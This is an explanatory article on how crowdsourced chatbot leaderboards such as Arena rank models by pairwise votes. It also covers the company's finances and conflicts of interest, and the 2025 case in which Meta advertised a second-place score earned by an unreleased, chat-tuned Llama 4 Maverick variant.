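# How Developers Compete for Rank on Crowdsourced Chatbot Leaderboards, and What the Rankings Are Worth

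## How pairwise votes become a ranking

A preference arena is a website that ranks language models by public vote. A visitor types a question, two unnamed models answer it, and the visitor picks the answer they prefer. Statistical software then turns the votes into a ranking. The largest of these sites opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, later became LMArena, and has been called Arena since January 2026. According to Arena (2026), its main text ranking on 22 November 2026 was based on 9.2 million votes on 427 models. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that consumers, investors and technology companies all treat such rankings as a credible sign of quality. Developers therefore have reason to care about moving even a few places.

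### One battle

Arena calls each comparison a battle. The user types a prompt, and the site shows answers from two models side by side without naming them. The user can keep chatting with the same pair until they prefer one, or vote "tie" or "both are bad" if they can't choose. The site reveals the names as soon as the user votes. It then picks new models for the next prompt, according to Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode*. Arena's *FAQ* states that only votes cast before the reveal count towards the ranking. Some of the names are code names, because developers also use the site to test unreleased models.

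Many visitors come to Arena to chat with one model of their choice. Arena now turns a tenth of those sessions into battles between two randomly chosen models, and since May 2026 the votes from these battles have also counted towards the ranking. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* reports that this brought more votes per day, longer and harder prompts, and more coding. It also reports two new biases among users in these sessions, who favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the one they had just been talking to.

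LMSYS, a research group centred on the University of California, Berkeley, created the site shortly after releasing an open chatbot named Vicuna. Zheng, Sheng and colleagues (2023) announced the project in *Chatbot Arena* on 3 May 2023, with nine models and 4,700 votes from its first week. Vicuna, the group's own model, came first in that initial ranking.

Chiang, Zheng and colleagues published the founding paper, *Chatbot Arena*, in March 2024. They argued that a live vote was better than the usual test, a fixed set of questions with an answer key. Fixed questions leak into the text that developers train on, so a model can score well from memory, but developers can't train on questions that users haven't typed yet. Many things people want from a chatbot, such as a poem or a travel plan, also have no answer key. Hiding the models' names was supposed to keep brand loyalty from swaying the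 votes.

### The Bradley-Terry model

A vote records a winner and nothing about the margin. To get from there to a ranking, Arena uses a model that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives every competitor a single number for strength, here written ξ, and ties the chance of winning to the difference between two strengths:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\xi_A - \xi_B)}}$$

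Equal strengths give 50%. Adding the same amount to every strength changes no probability, so only differences carry information.

The strengths cannot be observed directly, so Arena estimates them by maximum likelihood, which means finding the numbers that make the votes users cast most probable. Suppose A beats B in 60 battles out of 100, and B beats C in 60 out of 100. Odds of 60 to 40 correspond to a difference in strength of 0.41, so A should be 0.81 above C and beat it about 69 times in 100. If A wins only 60 of its 100 battles against C, no three numbers reproduce all three results exactly. The best fit puts 0.27 between neighbours, which predicts 57 wins for A over B, 57 for B over C and 63 for A over C. Each model's predicted total matches its actual total (120 for A). When every pair has met equally often, as here, the ranking is the order of total wins, which voting theorists call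 the Borda count.

Strengths of 0.27 look odd on a leaderboard, so Arena stretches them onto the scale that chess players know. The code in *Chatbot Arena and the Elo rating system* (2024), a tutorial that borrows from the site's own notebook, uses a scale of 400, a base of 10 and a starting value of 1,000. In formulas, with S for the resulting Arena score:

$$S = 1000 + \frac{400}{\ln 10}\,\xi, \qquad P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(S_A - S_B)/400}}$$

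A 400-point lead therefore means odds of ten to one, and the gap of 0.27 in the example becomes 47 points. This rescaling doesn't change the order of the models or any predicted win rate.

Arena also adds terms to the formula to correct for the two biases in converted chat sessions. Other terms correct for the effect of a response's length and formatting on voters, an adjustment called style control.

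### Why it is not an Elo rating

People often call these numbers Elo ratings, after the system that chess federations use, and at first they were. In an Elo system each player's rating moves after every game:

$$R_A' = R_A + K\,(\text{actual result} - \text{expected result})$$

The constant K sets how much each game can change a rating. Recent games count more than old ones, which suits chess because players improve and decline. The same games in a different order give different ratings.

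LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), a blog post from that December, explains why the group switched to the Bradley-Terry model. The running ratings were unstable, and the organisers had been steadying them by shuffling the votes into 1,000 different orders. They didn't need running updates, because they had the complete record of battles and most models stay the same from month to month. So they fitted one Bradley-Terry model to the whole history, counting a tie as half a win and half a loss, and the order of the votes no longer affected the ratings. In its current FAQ, Arena names Bradley-Terry as its method and describes it only as similar to the Elo system.

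The new method assumes that each model's strength is fixed, so when LMSYS switched to it, the team separated the votes it had been pooling for the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4. The older version scored 1,201 and the newer one 1,152. Users may have preferred the older model, but LMSYS also suggested that the users or their prompts might have changed over the summer, or that the older version had gained by never facing models that arrived after its retirement. The scores alone could not distinguish these explanations, so LMSYS put the older version back online to collect new votes.

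### What a gap in points amounts to

A small difference in Arena score only slightly changes the chance that one model's answer will beat another's. The table shows the formula's results for three gaps. The last column gives the number of direct battles needed to shrink the 95% margin of error on the win rate to the size of the higher-scoring model's advantage.

| Gap in Arena score | Stronger model's expected share of wins | Direct battles needed |
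|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 50.3% | about 116,000 |
| 20 points | 52.9% | about 1,160 |
| 56 points | 58.0% | about 150 |

The first figure comes from the margin of error on a win rate. After n battles between nearly equal models, the observed win rate has a standard error of 0.5/√n, so the 95% margin is 1.96 times that, or 0.98/√n. A 2-point lead moves the win rate by 0.29 percentage points, and the margin shrinks to that size after roughly 116,000 battles. Even with that many battles, the test would detect a true 2-point gap only about half the time. Detecting it 80% of the time takes about 237,000 battles.

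The site collects far fewer votes than that for any single pair. Hays and colleagues report that a pair usually gets tens to hundreds of votes, and a model gets thousands to tens of thousands. They also report that in March 2026 the first-place model won 58% of the time against the twentieth-place model. That win rate corresponds to a gap of about 56 points.

If models A and B have each played hundreds of battles against C, D and E, the fit can compare A and B without any direct battles between them. But distinguishing two models 2 points apart from this indirect evidence would require more than 200,000 votes for each.

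### Intervals and ranks

Arena publishes a 95% confidence interval with each score. If the method's assumptions hold, about 95 in 100 such intervals contain the model's true score. The margin of error shrinks with the square root of the number of votes. For a model facing evenly matched opponents whose strengths are well known, it is about 22 points either way after 1,000 votes and about 7 after 10,000. Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, requires at least 1,000 votes for a place in the ranking, though most models get more.

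The consequences for ranks are large. LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, which announces the open-source code behind the leaderboards, includes a sample ranking of ten models based on votes that the company released in July 2025. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro leads with a score of 1,124 and an interval from 1,118 to 1,131, which overlaps with no other model's. xAI's Grok 4 is third with 1,093, but its interval runs from 1,078 to 1,108. Only Gemini's interval lies wholly above that range, and only two models' intervals lie wholly below it. On this evidence, Grok 4 could rank anywhere from second to eighth.

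The founding paper dealt with this by letting models share a rank. A model's rank was one plus the number of models whose whole interval lay above its own, so several models could tie for first. In November 2025 Arena began giving each model a "raw rank", which is its place in the order of scores, and a "rank spread", which runs from the best to the worst place the intervals allow. Grok 4 in the sample would have a raw rank of 3 and a spread of 2 to 8. Arena presents the change as a gain in accuracy, and the spread does hold more information than a shared rank. But a press release is likely to quote only the raw rank, which puts one model first even when the votes cannot show which model is best.

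A model's rank depends on the whole table, and if each model's interval is right 95% of the time, all of them are right at once less often than that. Chiang and colleagues acknowledged that ranks strictly require intervals wide enough for all of them to be correct together 95% of the time.

### Which pairs meet

Some pairs of models are deliberately matched far more often than others. Chiang and colleagues wrote a rule that favours the pair for which one more vote would reduce uncertainty the most. In a simulation built on 213,576 real votes, choosing pairs at random required 54% more data than the rule to estimate pairwise win rates to a given precision, but only 5% more to estimate the scores.

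Other reasons have more to do with the audience. Under an earlier policy, LMArena gave a new model five times the normal weight in the draw until it had 3,000 votes, and gave the top ten models triple weight so that visitors would have a good experience. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, the policy of 30 April 2026, still mentioned extra sampling for new and leading models. The current text mentions only adjustments for "leaderboard integrity and overall user experience".

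To stop uneven sampling from distorting the scores, the fit divides each vote's weight by the probability of drawing that pair. If one pair is five times as likely to come up as another, each of its votes counts a fifth as much. Arena's claim that the scores therefore remain unbiased however it sets the probabilities is too strong, because reweighting can't narrow the wide interval of a model that seldom appears or replace missing votes for pairs that never meet. A chatbot that retired in 2023, for example, has no battles against the models of 2026, so the fit can compare them only through chains of intermediate opponents.

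### What the arithmetic takes for granted

The confidence interval accounts only for chance variation in which votes came in. The ranking's accuracy otherwise depends on assumptions about how the votes arose.

The fit treats each vote as a sincere judgement of two answers. If a group of users can recognise a model and want it to rise, their votes still count as evidence of quality. A model's strength is also an average over the questions users bring, so anyone who can choose enough of the questions can shift it without casting a dishonest vote. The fit also doesn't account for selective publication. If a developer tests ten equally good versions of a model and publishes only the highest score, that score will be too high on average because it was the one most helped by chance, and its interval will be no wider to reflect this.

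Chiang and colleagues had evidence on the first two points. By January 2024 they had about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, with 77% of conversations in English. They used clustering software to sort the prompts by topic and found 600 clusters, the largest of which held only 1% of the prompts. The gap between strong and weak models varied widely by topic. When another model judged the answers, GPT-4 beat Meta's Llama 2 70B on 97% of sample prompts about programming games in Python, but on only 53% of those about film recommendations. The two models will thus score closer together if the crowd asks mostly about films. Chiang's team expected their users to be mainly hobbyists and researchers, and warned that the prompts might not resemble professional use.

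"Chatbot Arena: An Open Platform for Evaluating LLMs by Human Preference" compares users' votes with experts' votes on 160 battles between GPT-4 Turbo and one of two weaker models. The experts were Berkeley graduate students, who did not know which model was which and spent three to five minutes on each battle, checking facts with a search engine. Users agreed with the experts 73% to 83% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 79% to 90% of the time. The paper attributes most of the difference to users who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors, and concludes that the votes were of decent quality.

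Those figures are weaker evidence than they seem, because users and experts alike mostly chose GPT-4 Turbo. Users preferred it in 76% to 81% of the battles and experts in 83% to 89%. Leaving ties aside, two people who chose it at those rates without reading the answers would agree 67% to 75% of the time. In one of the four comparisons between users and an expert, the actual agreement was no higher than that. The battles were also far more lopsided than those near the top of the ranking today. A win rate of 81% corresponds to a gap of about 250 points, while only 56 points separated first place from twentieth in March 2026. The founding paper has no such test for models that close together.

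## What a high rank is worth, and who pays the company that publishes it

The top models have similar scores, but their order matters to the companies that make them, and those companies are now Arena's main customers. According to *$100M/year Nielsen of LLMs*, Asplund's profile for the investor-research firm Sacra, the site earned nothing in its first two and a half years. By June 2026, Arena was selling evaluations at a rate of $100 million a year.

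### From university project to company

Volunteers, university money and sponsors kept Chatbot Arena running at first. The sponsors included the venture capital firms Andreessen Horowitz and Lightspeed, according to *LMArena*, Zhang's company profile for Contrary Research. Both later invested in the company. In September 2024 LMSYS announced that the project had its own website, and in April 2025 the team said it was forming a company. LMArena said then that it hadn't "fully worked out the business model", but it expected AI companies to want neutral evaluations that would help them develop models faster.

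| Date | Event | Valuation | Run-rate revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Raised $100 million (seed round) | $600 million | none |
| September 2025 | Began selling AI Evaluations | – | – |
| January 2026 | Raised $150 million (Series A) | $1.7 billion | $30 million |
| June 2026 | Announced its revenue milestone | – | $100 million |
| October 2026 | Raised $200 million (Series B) | $3.1 billion | over $100 million |

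The company announced the first two sums itself but gave no valuation. The $600 million valuation comes from Asplund. The $1.7 billion valuation, which includes the new money, comes from *LMArena Secures $150 Million Series A* (2026), a notice from Cooley, the law firm that advised Arena on the deal. The source for the October round is *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026), from the financial news site HedgeCo.Net.

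Arena's chief executive, Angelopoulos, announced the June revenue figure in *$100M in eight months*. It is a run rate, meaning recent revenue scaled up to a full year, so it amounts to about $8.3 million a month, up from $2.5 million a month at the $30 million rate of December 2025. If sales rose steadily, Arena took in roughly $38 million from December through June. Felicis, the venture capital firm that co-led the January round, wrote late in 2025 that Arena was on track to exceed $25 million in revenue by the end of the year. That figure is almost certainly a run rate too, because the paid service would by then have been on sale for less than four months.

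### What the customers buy

LMArena launched AI Evaluations on 16 September 2025 for developers and for businesses that use AI in their own products. Customers get a detailed assessment of how a model performs with Arena's visitors, including its strengths and weaknesses. LMArena also gives them a representative sample of the feedback, so that they can check the analysis, and commits to a delivery date.

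Arena gets people's ratings of AI answers for far less than a conventional supplier would pay. Mercor, which recruits professionals to grade them, charges developers $60 to $200 an hour for people such as doctors and lawyers, according to Asplund. Arena's visitors vote without pay, in return for free use of leading models, some of them unreleased. Asplund compares Arena to Nielsen, which measures television audiences, because Arena collects the public's preferences and sells them to the companies whose products the public is judging.

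Customers also want help building models. Angelopoulos has said Arena competes "for the same dollar" as Mercor, Surge and Scale AI, according to The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026). Those companies supply human judgements for post-training, when a developer adjusts a model's behaviour after its initial training. A developer can therefore use what it learns from AI Evaluations to make a model that Arena's voters will like better.

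The Next Web also reports that customers pay according to use, and Angelopoulos told the news site TechCrunch the same. Arena nevertheless called its $100 million annual recurring revenue, a term that normally means subscriptions that customers are expected to renew. According to Sacra, the company meters evaluation campaigns, battles, votes and prompts. A developer that tests a dozen models in spring and none in summer would pay a lot and then very little, so Arena's income depends on how actively developers test and release models.

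The customers are harder to identify. Zhang names OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta among the main ones, but the uses Zhang describes include the free public ranking, so the list doesn't show which of them pay. LMArena's announcements mention "labs" and "enterprises" without naming any. In *Investing in LMArena*, a16z wrote that regulated industries were trying out private arenas and that government agencies were "already engaging". It named none of them, and as a shareholder it gains if others believe in the demand.

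Arena has added rankings that go beyond votes on pairs of answers. In Agent Mode, introduced in 2026, a model carries out a task in several steps, such as searching the web and writing code. Arena counted 160,480 such tasks in one week. Its agent ranking covers 69 models, with scores based on signals such as whether the model completed the task and whether the user praised it or complained. In October 2026 the company released an Alignment Index, which is meant to measure how far models depart from human values in real use. The index compared 27 models across 90,000 agent sessions. The company has also been adding rankings for professions such as law and medicine, and planned to show speed and cost beside performance, according to TBPN Digest's *LM Arena raises $150M at $1.7B valuation* (2026). Buyers could use the speed and cost figures to weigh quality against price, while the added rankings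 give developers more first places to compete for.

### Evidence that rank pays

Hays and colleagues claimed that consumers, investors and technology companies trust arena rankings, and cited one article for each group. For consumers, they cited a 2024 Tom's Guide report that Anthropic's Claude had pushed GPT-4 into second place. The change of leader was evidently news, but the coverage doesn't show whether any reader switched chatbots.

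As evidence about investors, they cited a January 2025 Barron's article on the stock market's alarm over the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The effect of rank is hard to separate here from the effect of the other news investors had just received. DeepSeek had reported training its model for a small fraction of what American companies were thought to spend, which would have worried shareholders in those companies and their suppliers whatever the model's rank on Arena.

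The third article was an announcement by Alibaba's cloud business that its Qwen2.5-Max model had secured top rankings in Chatbot Arena. This is good evidence that Alibaba thought its rank was worth advertising. The Next Web reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also routinely cite Arena rankings when they launch models. People place bets on which company will lead the ranking. So there is solid evidence that developers seek publicity from high ranks and that journalists supply it.

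Developers seem to care about more than first place overall. Hays and colleagues point out that in August 2025 OpenAI released open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, and eventually entered them on Arena although they were clearly weaker than OpenAI's flagship. Such a model can't win the main ranking, but it can lead its own class, where buyers who need a downloadable model will look. The researchers therefore assumed in their mathematical model that developers benefit from each class they lead. They made this assumption to study strategy and did not estimate the benefit's monetary value.

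Developers' spending is more informative, though easy to misread. Arena's revenue shows that its customers value its evaluations highly, but it doesn't show what a high rank is worth, because they are paying for feedback and would receive it even if their model ranked twentieth. Sacra describes a case closer to paying for rank at Design Arena, another preference arena, where developers pay for "launch-day benchmarking" along with private tests, preference data and diagnostic analysis. A test timed for a launch sounds useful for marketing. Sacra estimates the site's run-rate revenue at $60 million in July 2026, but that figure covers all four services.

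There is less evidence on procurement. In TBPN Digest's account of the January funding round, the case for investing is that companies spend millions on AI and have no reliable, independent way to compare models. That is a reason for buyers to want a neutral ranking, but the account names no contract that depended on one. Zhang cites contrary evidence from a 2024 Scale AI report, in which 72% of businesses developing AI systems said they ran their own evaluations. Scale sells evaluation services and benefits if businesses think everyone needs them, but the finding is plausible, since a bank choosing a model to summarise loan files can test the candidates on loan files. The bank might still use a public ranking to decide which five models to test, in which case a developer whose model fell from third place to ninth could lose the chance to compete.

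None of these sources measures how much a higher rank adds to a developer's sales. Comparing sales across ranks wouldn't settle it, since a better model will attract both more votes and more customers even if no customer has heard of Arena. A better test would compare pairs of models whose scores have overlapping confidence intervals, because one can place first and the other fourth largely by luck. If the higher-ranked models gained more customers across many such pairs, the difference would be the effect of rank itself. The test would require sales figures for each model, which developers seldom publish.

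### The companies it ranks

TechCrunch described the conflict of interest in a headline, which Briefly's *The leaderboard "you can't game," funded by the companies it ranks* repeats above a short summary. The summary adds that Arena has backing from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The published investor lists don't support this claim if "backing" means owning shares. LMArena named a16z, the University of California's investment office, Lightspeed, Felicis, Kleiner Perkins and two smaller firms as investors in the seed round. The January list is nearly the same. For October, HedgeCo.Net names Lightspeed and Khosla Ventures as lead investors, joined by the investment arms of Salesforce and Dell and several other funds. None of the three developers appears in these lists, but LMArena's seed list ends with "and others", so a small undisclosed stake is possible.

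Some of Arena's investors have also invested in companies whose models it ranks. Khosla Ventures was an early investor in OpenAI, and Lightspeed led a large funding round for Anthropic in March 2025. These investments are relevant to Arena's independence even if neither firm interferes with the rankings.

The larger problem is that the developers are Arena's customers. Arena decides how many unreleased models a developer may test and on what terms, and it charges by volume. A developer that tries ten variants will normally use more battles and votes than one that tries two, and so pay more. Limiting such testing might make the ranking fairer, but it would reduce Arena's sales. Investors who valued the company at about 31 times its run-rate revenue in October are counting on those sales to grow.

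Arena has responded to this worry with several promises. When it became a company, it said the leaderboard would never be biased for or against any provider. When it launched AI Evaluations, it promised to evaluate every publicly released model by the same method regardless of commercial interest, to keep key datasets public, and to offer flexible prices to non-profit institutions and developers of open-weight models. According to Briefly, the founders call this arrangement "structural neutrality". The idea is that the method protects the rankings from bias, because voting is blind and paying Arena changes neither the votes nor the formula.

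This is a good answer to the crudest suspicion, that a developer could buy points. To sell them, Arena would have to invent votes, discard genuine ones or treat one company's models differently in the calculation. The ranking code is public, so outsiders could recompute the scores and notice a discrepancy if they had the votes, but they have few of them. In its January 2026 funding announcement, LMArena reported that users had cast 50 million votes since May 2025 and that it had released data on 145,000 battles, or about three for every thousand votes. Not every vote counts towards a ranking, and publishing users' conversations raises privacy problems, but a sample of that size can't confirm the scores of 400 models.

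The formula also lets Arena choose which models to admit, how often each one appears and when to retire it. The company promised to reserve "a sizable portion" of the sampling for models that are public or open source, without saying how large. In an earlier post defending its practices, LMArena said that more than 40% of battles included an open model. Each battle has two models, so if 40% of battles included an open one, open models could have filled as few as 20% of the places.

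Scoring two models with the same voters and the same formula doesn't give their developers equal chances if one has bought months of detailed feedback and the other has bought none. Discounts for small developers narrow that gap but don't close it. Developers commonly tested models under code names before the paid service existed, so payment didn't create the advantage, but it gave Arena a financial reason to extend it. Arena's researchers also study how to raise scores. In November 2026 they described software agents that try out an application and judge it, and reported that training on these judgements raised a model's score by 50 Arena points, enough to beat the earlier version about 57% of the time. They published the result, so any developer can use it.

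According to TBPN Digest, Arena also has a commercial reason to be trustworthy, since the company's value lies in its independence and selling rank would destroy that value. This argument is persuasive against open corruption but weaker against small favours, such as a generous testing allowance or a quick answer to one customer's complaint about sampling, because a favour that outsiders can't detect does little harm to a reputation. Angelopoulos's revenue announcement doesn't break revenue down by customer, so outsiders also can't tell how much Arena would lose if one large developer took its business elsewhere.

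Developers can take their business to Arena's competitors, which include Design Arena and SEAL Showdown. The Next Web overlooked both when it wrote in June 2026 that Arena had no direct competitor left after Yupp, another site where the public compared models, closed in March. Scale AI launched SEAL Showdown, a public ranking, within a week of AI Evaluations, according to Bloomberg Government's *Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena* (2025). SEAL Showdown's voters are unpaid contributors in more than 100 countries. Scale has its own conflict of interest, since Meta bought 49% of it in June 2025. Competition gives readers a second ranking to check against Arena's, but it also gives Arena a reason to keep its largest customers happy.

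## Meta's Llama 4 and the version that was not released

In April 2025 Meta advertised a second-place Arena score for its new Llama 4 Maverick model, but the score belonged to a version it did not release. A few days later LMArena, as the site was then called, ranked the released version 32nd. LMArena was not yet selling evaluations, so income from developers can't explain how it handled the case, though it already hoped for such income.

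### The announcement

Llama is Meta's family of open-weight models. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), published on Saturday 5 April, introduced two new models, Scout and the larger Maverick, and invited readers to download both that day. Meta claimed "a best-in-class performance to cost ratio" for Maverick and supported the claim with an LMArena score of 1417, which it attributed in the same sentence to "an experimental chat version".

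That score put the model above OpenAI's GPT-4o and just below Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025). Small print in Meta's materials described the tested version as "optimized for conversationality". Everywhere else in the announcement, "Maverick" meant the downloadable model.

The claim about cost therefore combined the released model's price with the chat version's performance. Maverick is cheap to run because it uses only 17 billion of its 400 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, for each token (a word or piece of a word). The chat version was presumably about as cheap per token, but it wrote longer answers. Companies that offer Maverick charge by the token, so each answer would have cost more. Readers could look up the price of the released model only.

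### How outsiders noticed

Interconnects' *Llama 4* (2025), an analysis from a newsletter on AI research, reports that many users saw Maverick behave drastically differently on LMArena than on other services. The difference remained even when they used Meta's recommended system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation starts.

This alone didn't prove that there were two models, because companies that host a new open-weight model often set it up incorrectly, and a badly configured copy can give much worse answers than the original. The wording of Meta's own announcement settled the question. The news site TechCrunch was the first to report the wording, according to The Verge, and readers then went back to the announcement and found the phrase they had missed.

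One of them was Simon Willison, an independent AI researcher who follows new models closely. He told The Verge that Maverick's second place had impressed him and that he regretted not reading the small print. If he missed the disclosure, most developers choosing a model would have missed it too.

### What the voters saw

LMArena responded by publishing more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles, including the prompts, both answers and the votes. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that in these battles the experimental version consistently wrote longer answers than its opponents, with more formatting and many emoticons. The Decoder took this as a sign that Meta had tuned the model for the ranking.

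The released version wasn't on the site yet, so none of these battles compared the two versions directly. The evidence on how they differed comes from people who had used both. By Interconnects' account, the LMArena version, which did better with voters, was the more irritating one to use. Interconnects found its character "juvenile" and thought the released model was "quite smart" and had a reasonable tone.

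When LMArena applied style control, the experimental version fell from second place to fifth, with a score of 1307. The three-place drop suggests that length and formatting explain only part of the model's success. It is a better guide to the effect of style than the 110-point drop in score, because the two scores come from separate fits and can't be compared directly.

Style control did not adjust for tone. Arena's *Sentiment Control* added the number of emojis and the emotional tone of the answers to the adjustment, using a Google model to classify the tone. The experimental Maverick and xAI's Grok 3 dropped in rank, while Anthropic's plainer Claude 3.7 rose. Arena's researchers cautioned that cheerful answers might also tend to be better, in which case the adjustment would remove some of the credit for real quality.

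### From second place to 32nd

LMArena added the downloadable version within a week of the launch. A user's post from 11 April, reproduced in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*, put it in 32nd place, and The Decoder gave the same rank a day later. Around the end of the month it was 35th, according to Patel in *Mark Zuckerberg*, a podcast interview with Meta's chief executive. Digital Watch's *Benchmark backlash hits Meta’s Maverick model* notes that older models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked above it.

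The Decoder noted that models' scores often differed only marginally, so a drop of thirty places can reflect a small gap in score. It also noted that Alibaba's older Qwen 2.5 ranked above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which many people used for serious work.

The released model did better on other tests. The evaluation firm Artificial Analysis initially gave Maverick 49 points on an index of seven standard tests, ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and just behind GPT-4o with 50 and DeepSeek's V3 with 53. The firm later raised Maverick's score to 50 after it began accepting multiple-choice answers in a wording it had previously marked wrong. Maverick ranked 15th of 101 models at its release on an index that the research group Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick*.

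Maverick did badly with long documents. Fiction.live, a site for interactive stories, tests whether models can follow a complicated plot. With texts of 120,000 tokens, Maverick answered 28.1% of the questions correctly and Gemini 2.5 Pro 90.6%. Meta had said that Maverick could handle a million tokens. Based on all these results, Maverick was a decent model with a serious weakness, and neither its second-place ranking nor its 32nd-place ranking reflected that.

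### A real score for a different product

The votes behind Meta's advertised results were genuine, so Interconnects went too far in calling the results "fake". Visitors preferred the experimental version's answers, and nobody has produced evidence that Meta or LMArena tampered with the votes or the formula. The score may still have been somewhat too high, because Meta had tested multiple private variants before the launch. *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* (Willison, 2025) reports that researchers later counted 27. But even an accurate score would have misled buyers, because Meta used it to promote a different model from the one visitors had rated. Willison told The Verge that he couldn't "even use the model that they got a high score on".

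Most buyers would have used Maverick as released, without the conversational tuning behind Meta's score. The weights are public, so other developers could tune the model for conversation as Meta had done, and Meta's spokesperson, Ashley Gabriel, said Meta looked forward to seeing how they customised it. For a company with its own training team, the score was therefore some evidence of what Maverick could do. But Meta didn't release the chat version or the data behind it, so such a company would have had to repeat the work without knowing whether it would get the same result.

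Meta apparently broke no explicit rule, according to The Verge. Heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* also says, despite its headline, that the site did not specifically forbid customised versions. The entry was named "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", so Meta didn't pass it off as the standard model on the site itself. The case against Meta is that it publicised the score prominently but disclosed the difference between the versions where few people would notice.

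### What LMArena and Meta said

Willison (2025) reproduced LMArena's statement on 8 April. LMArena said Meta's reading of its policy "did not match what we expect from model providers", and that the company should have stated plainly that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena promised to rank the public version and update its policies.

Willison later called this a "pseudo-apology", with some justification. LMArena had itself given second place to a model that the public couldn't obtain. It could have asked Meta whether the entry matched the release, or left it out of the public table until Meta released it. By 27 May, LMArena's policy limited the ranking to generally available models, which would have excluded the experimental version if the site had enforced it in April. Still, LMArena published the battles so that outsiders could judge the model for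 themselves, and it ranked the released version within days.

Meta admitted the substitution without apologising. Gabriel told The Verge that "we experiment with all types of custom variants". He described the entry as a version optimised for chat that "also performs well on LMArena", which makes the high score sound like a side effect.

Meta also faced a more serious accusation, spread by rumour, that it had trained Llama 4 on test sets, the questions used in standard benchmarks, so that the model could give memorised answers. Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, denied it, saying "that's simply not true and we would never do that". He attributed the uneven quality that users were seeing to hosting services that had not yet set the models up properly.

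The Arena episode doesn't contradict this denial, since a developer can tune a model for LMArena's voters without using any benchmark's test set. Al-Dahle's explanation about hosting was also plausible, and Interconnects independently suspected hosting problems behind some of the strangest test results. But hosting couldn't explain the gap between second place and 32nd, because the model Meta had entered was not the one it released.

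### Later accounts from inside Meta

About three weeks after the launch, Patel raised the released model's low rank with Mark Zuckerberg. Zuckerberg replied that it had been "relatively easy" for Meta's team to tune a version of Maverick that could be "way at the top", and that the released version had "no tuning for that at all". He described the tuning as a way to reach the top of the ranking, which goes further than Gabriel's description of a chat model that happened to do well there.

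Zuckerberg also said that such rankings were easy to game and often tested things that ordinary users of Meta's products didn't do. He said that optimising too much for them had "led us astray", because it hadn't produced the product that people used most or liked best. Zuckerberg had an obvious reason to play down a ranking in which Meta's model was 35th, three weeks after the company had used the same ranking to promote it. His admission about tuning is more credible than his criticism of the rankings, because the admission didn't help Meta.

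Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the "results were fudged a little bit". The team had "used different models for different benchmarks to give better results", according to the passage quoted in Slashdot's *Results Were Fudged*. Language Log's *Chomsky and the origins of AI research* dates the interview to 2 January 2026.

LeCun was a senior figure at Meta but not a close witness. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports that, by his own account, he had almost no involvement with Meta's language models after the first Llama. He was also leaving to start a company based on a rival approach, considered language models a dead end on the way to superintelligence, and openly criticized Meta's new head of AI. These are reasons to treat the details of his account with caution. The central point, that Meta used one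 model for the Arena score and released another, doesn't depend on LeCun, because Meta had already disclosed it.

LeCun's plural "benchmarks" may reveal something new. Meta's announcement also compared Maverick with its rivals on tests of coding, reasoning and images. If LeCun meant that some of those results came from other special versions, the substitution went beyond LMArena. He did not name a second case in the quoted words, and he may have meant only that the team used one model for LMArena and another for everything else. He did not accuse Meta of training on test sets.

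LeCun said the episode left Zuckerberg "really upset", and that Zuckerberg lost confidence in everyone involved and "basically sidelined the entire GenAI organization", the group that had built Llama 4. *Ex-Meta AI Chief Slams New Boss as ‘Young’ and ‘Inexperienced’* (Small, 2026) links the decision to both the model's poor reception and the accusations about benchmarks. The available accounts don't show which mattered more.

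### Pressure before the launch

Meta had reasons to want a high leaderboard score in April 2025. On launch day, The Letter Two's *Meta Launches Llama 4 Scout and Maverick, Open-Weight Multimodal Models* (2025) mentioned a report that Meta had delayed Llama 4 several times because it fell short of the company's technical expectations. The Verge attributes the report to the technology news site The Information, and adds that expectations had risen after an open-weight model from DeepSeek, a Chinese start-up, attracted so much attention. Meta had previously been the best-known developer of such models.

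The timing of the launch also looked odd. Meta released Llama 4 on a Saturday, when large companies rarely announce important products, and many people had expected it at LlamaCon, Meta's developer event on 29 April. Interconnects found a change in Meta's public code that pointed to a planned release on Monday 7 April, and wondered whether Meta had panicked. Zuckerberg said "That's when it was ready" when asked why the company had released the models at a weekend.

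The idea that Meta acted out of panic is a guess, and the experimental version's name is slight evidence against it. If "03-26" is a date, Meta had built that version by 26 March, ten days before the launch, so a last-minute rush can't explain why it existed. A rush might explain why Meta advertised the version's score, but nobody at Meta has said publicly who decided to do so or why. Zuckerberg's remark about having been led astray suggests that Meta had been tuning models for such rankings well before Llama 4 was late.

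## Private testing and the choice of which scores to publish

Before Meta entered its experimental Llama 4 model on Arena, it had secretly tested many others there. Arena lets developers submit several variants under code names, see each one's score privately, and then decide which to release. The public never sees the scores of the rest. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that this practice had inflated the scores of a few large companies. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes most of their claims.

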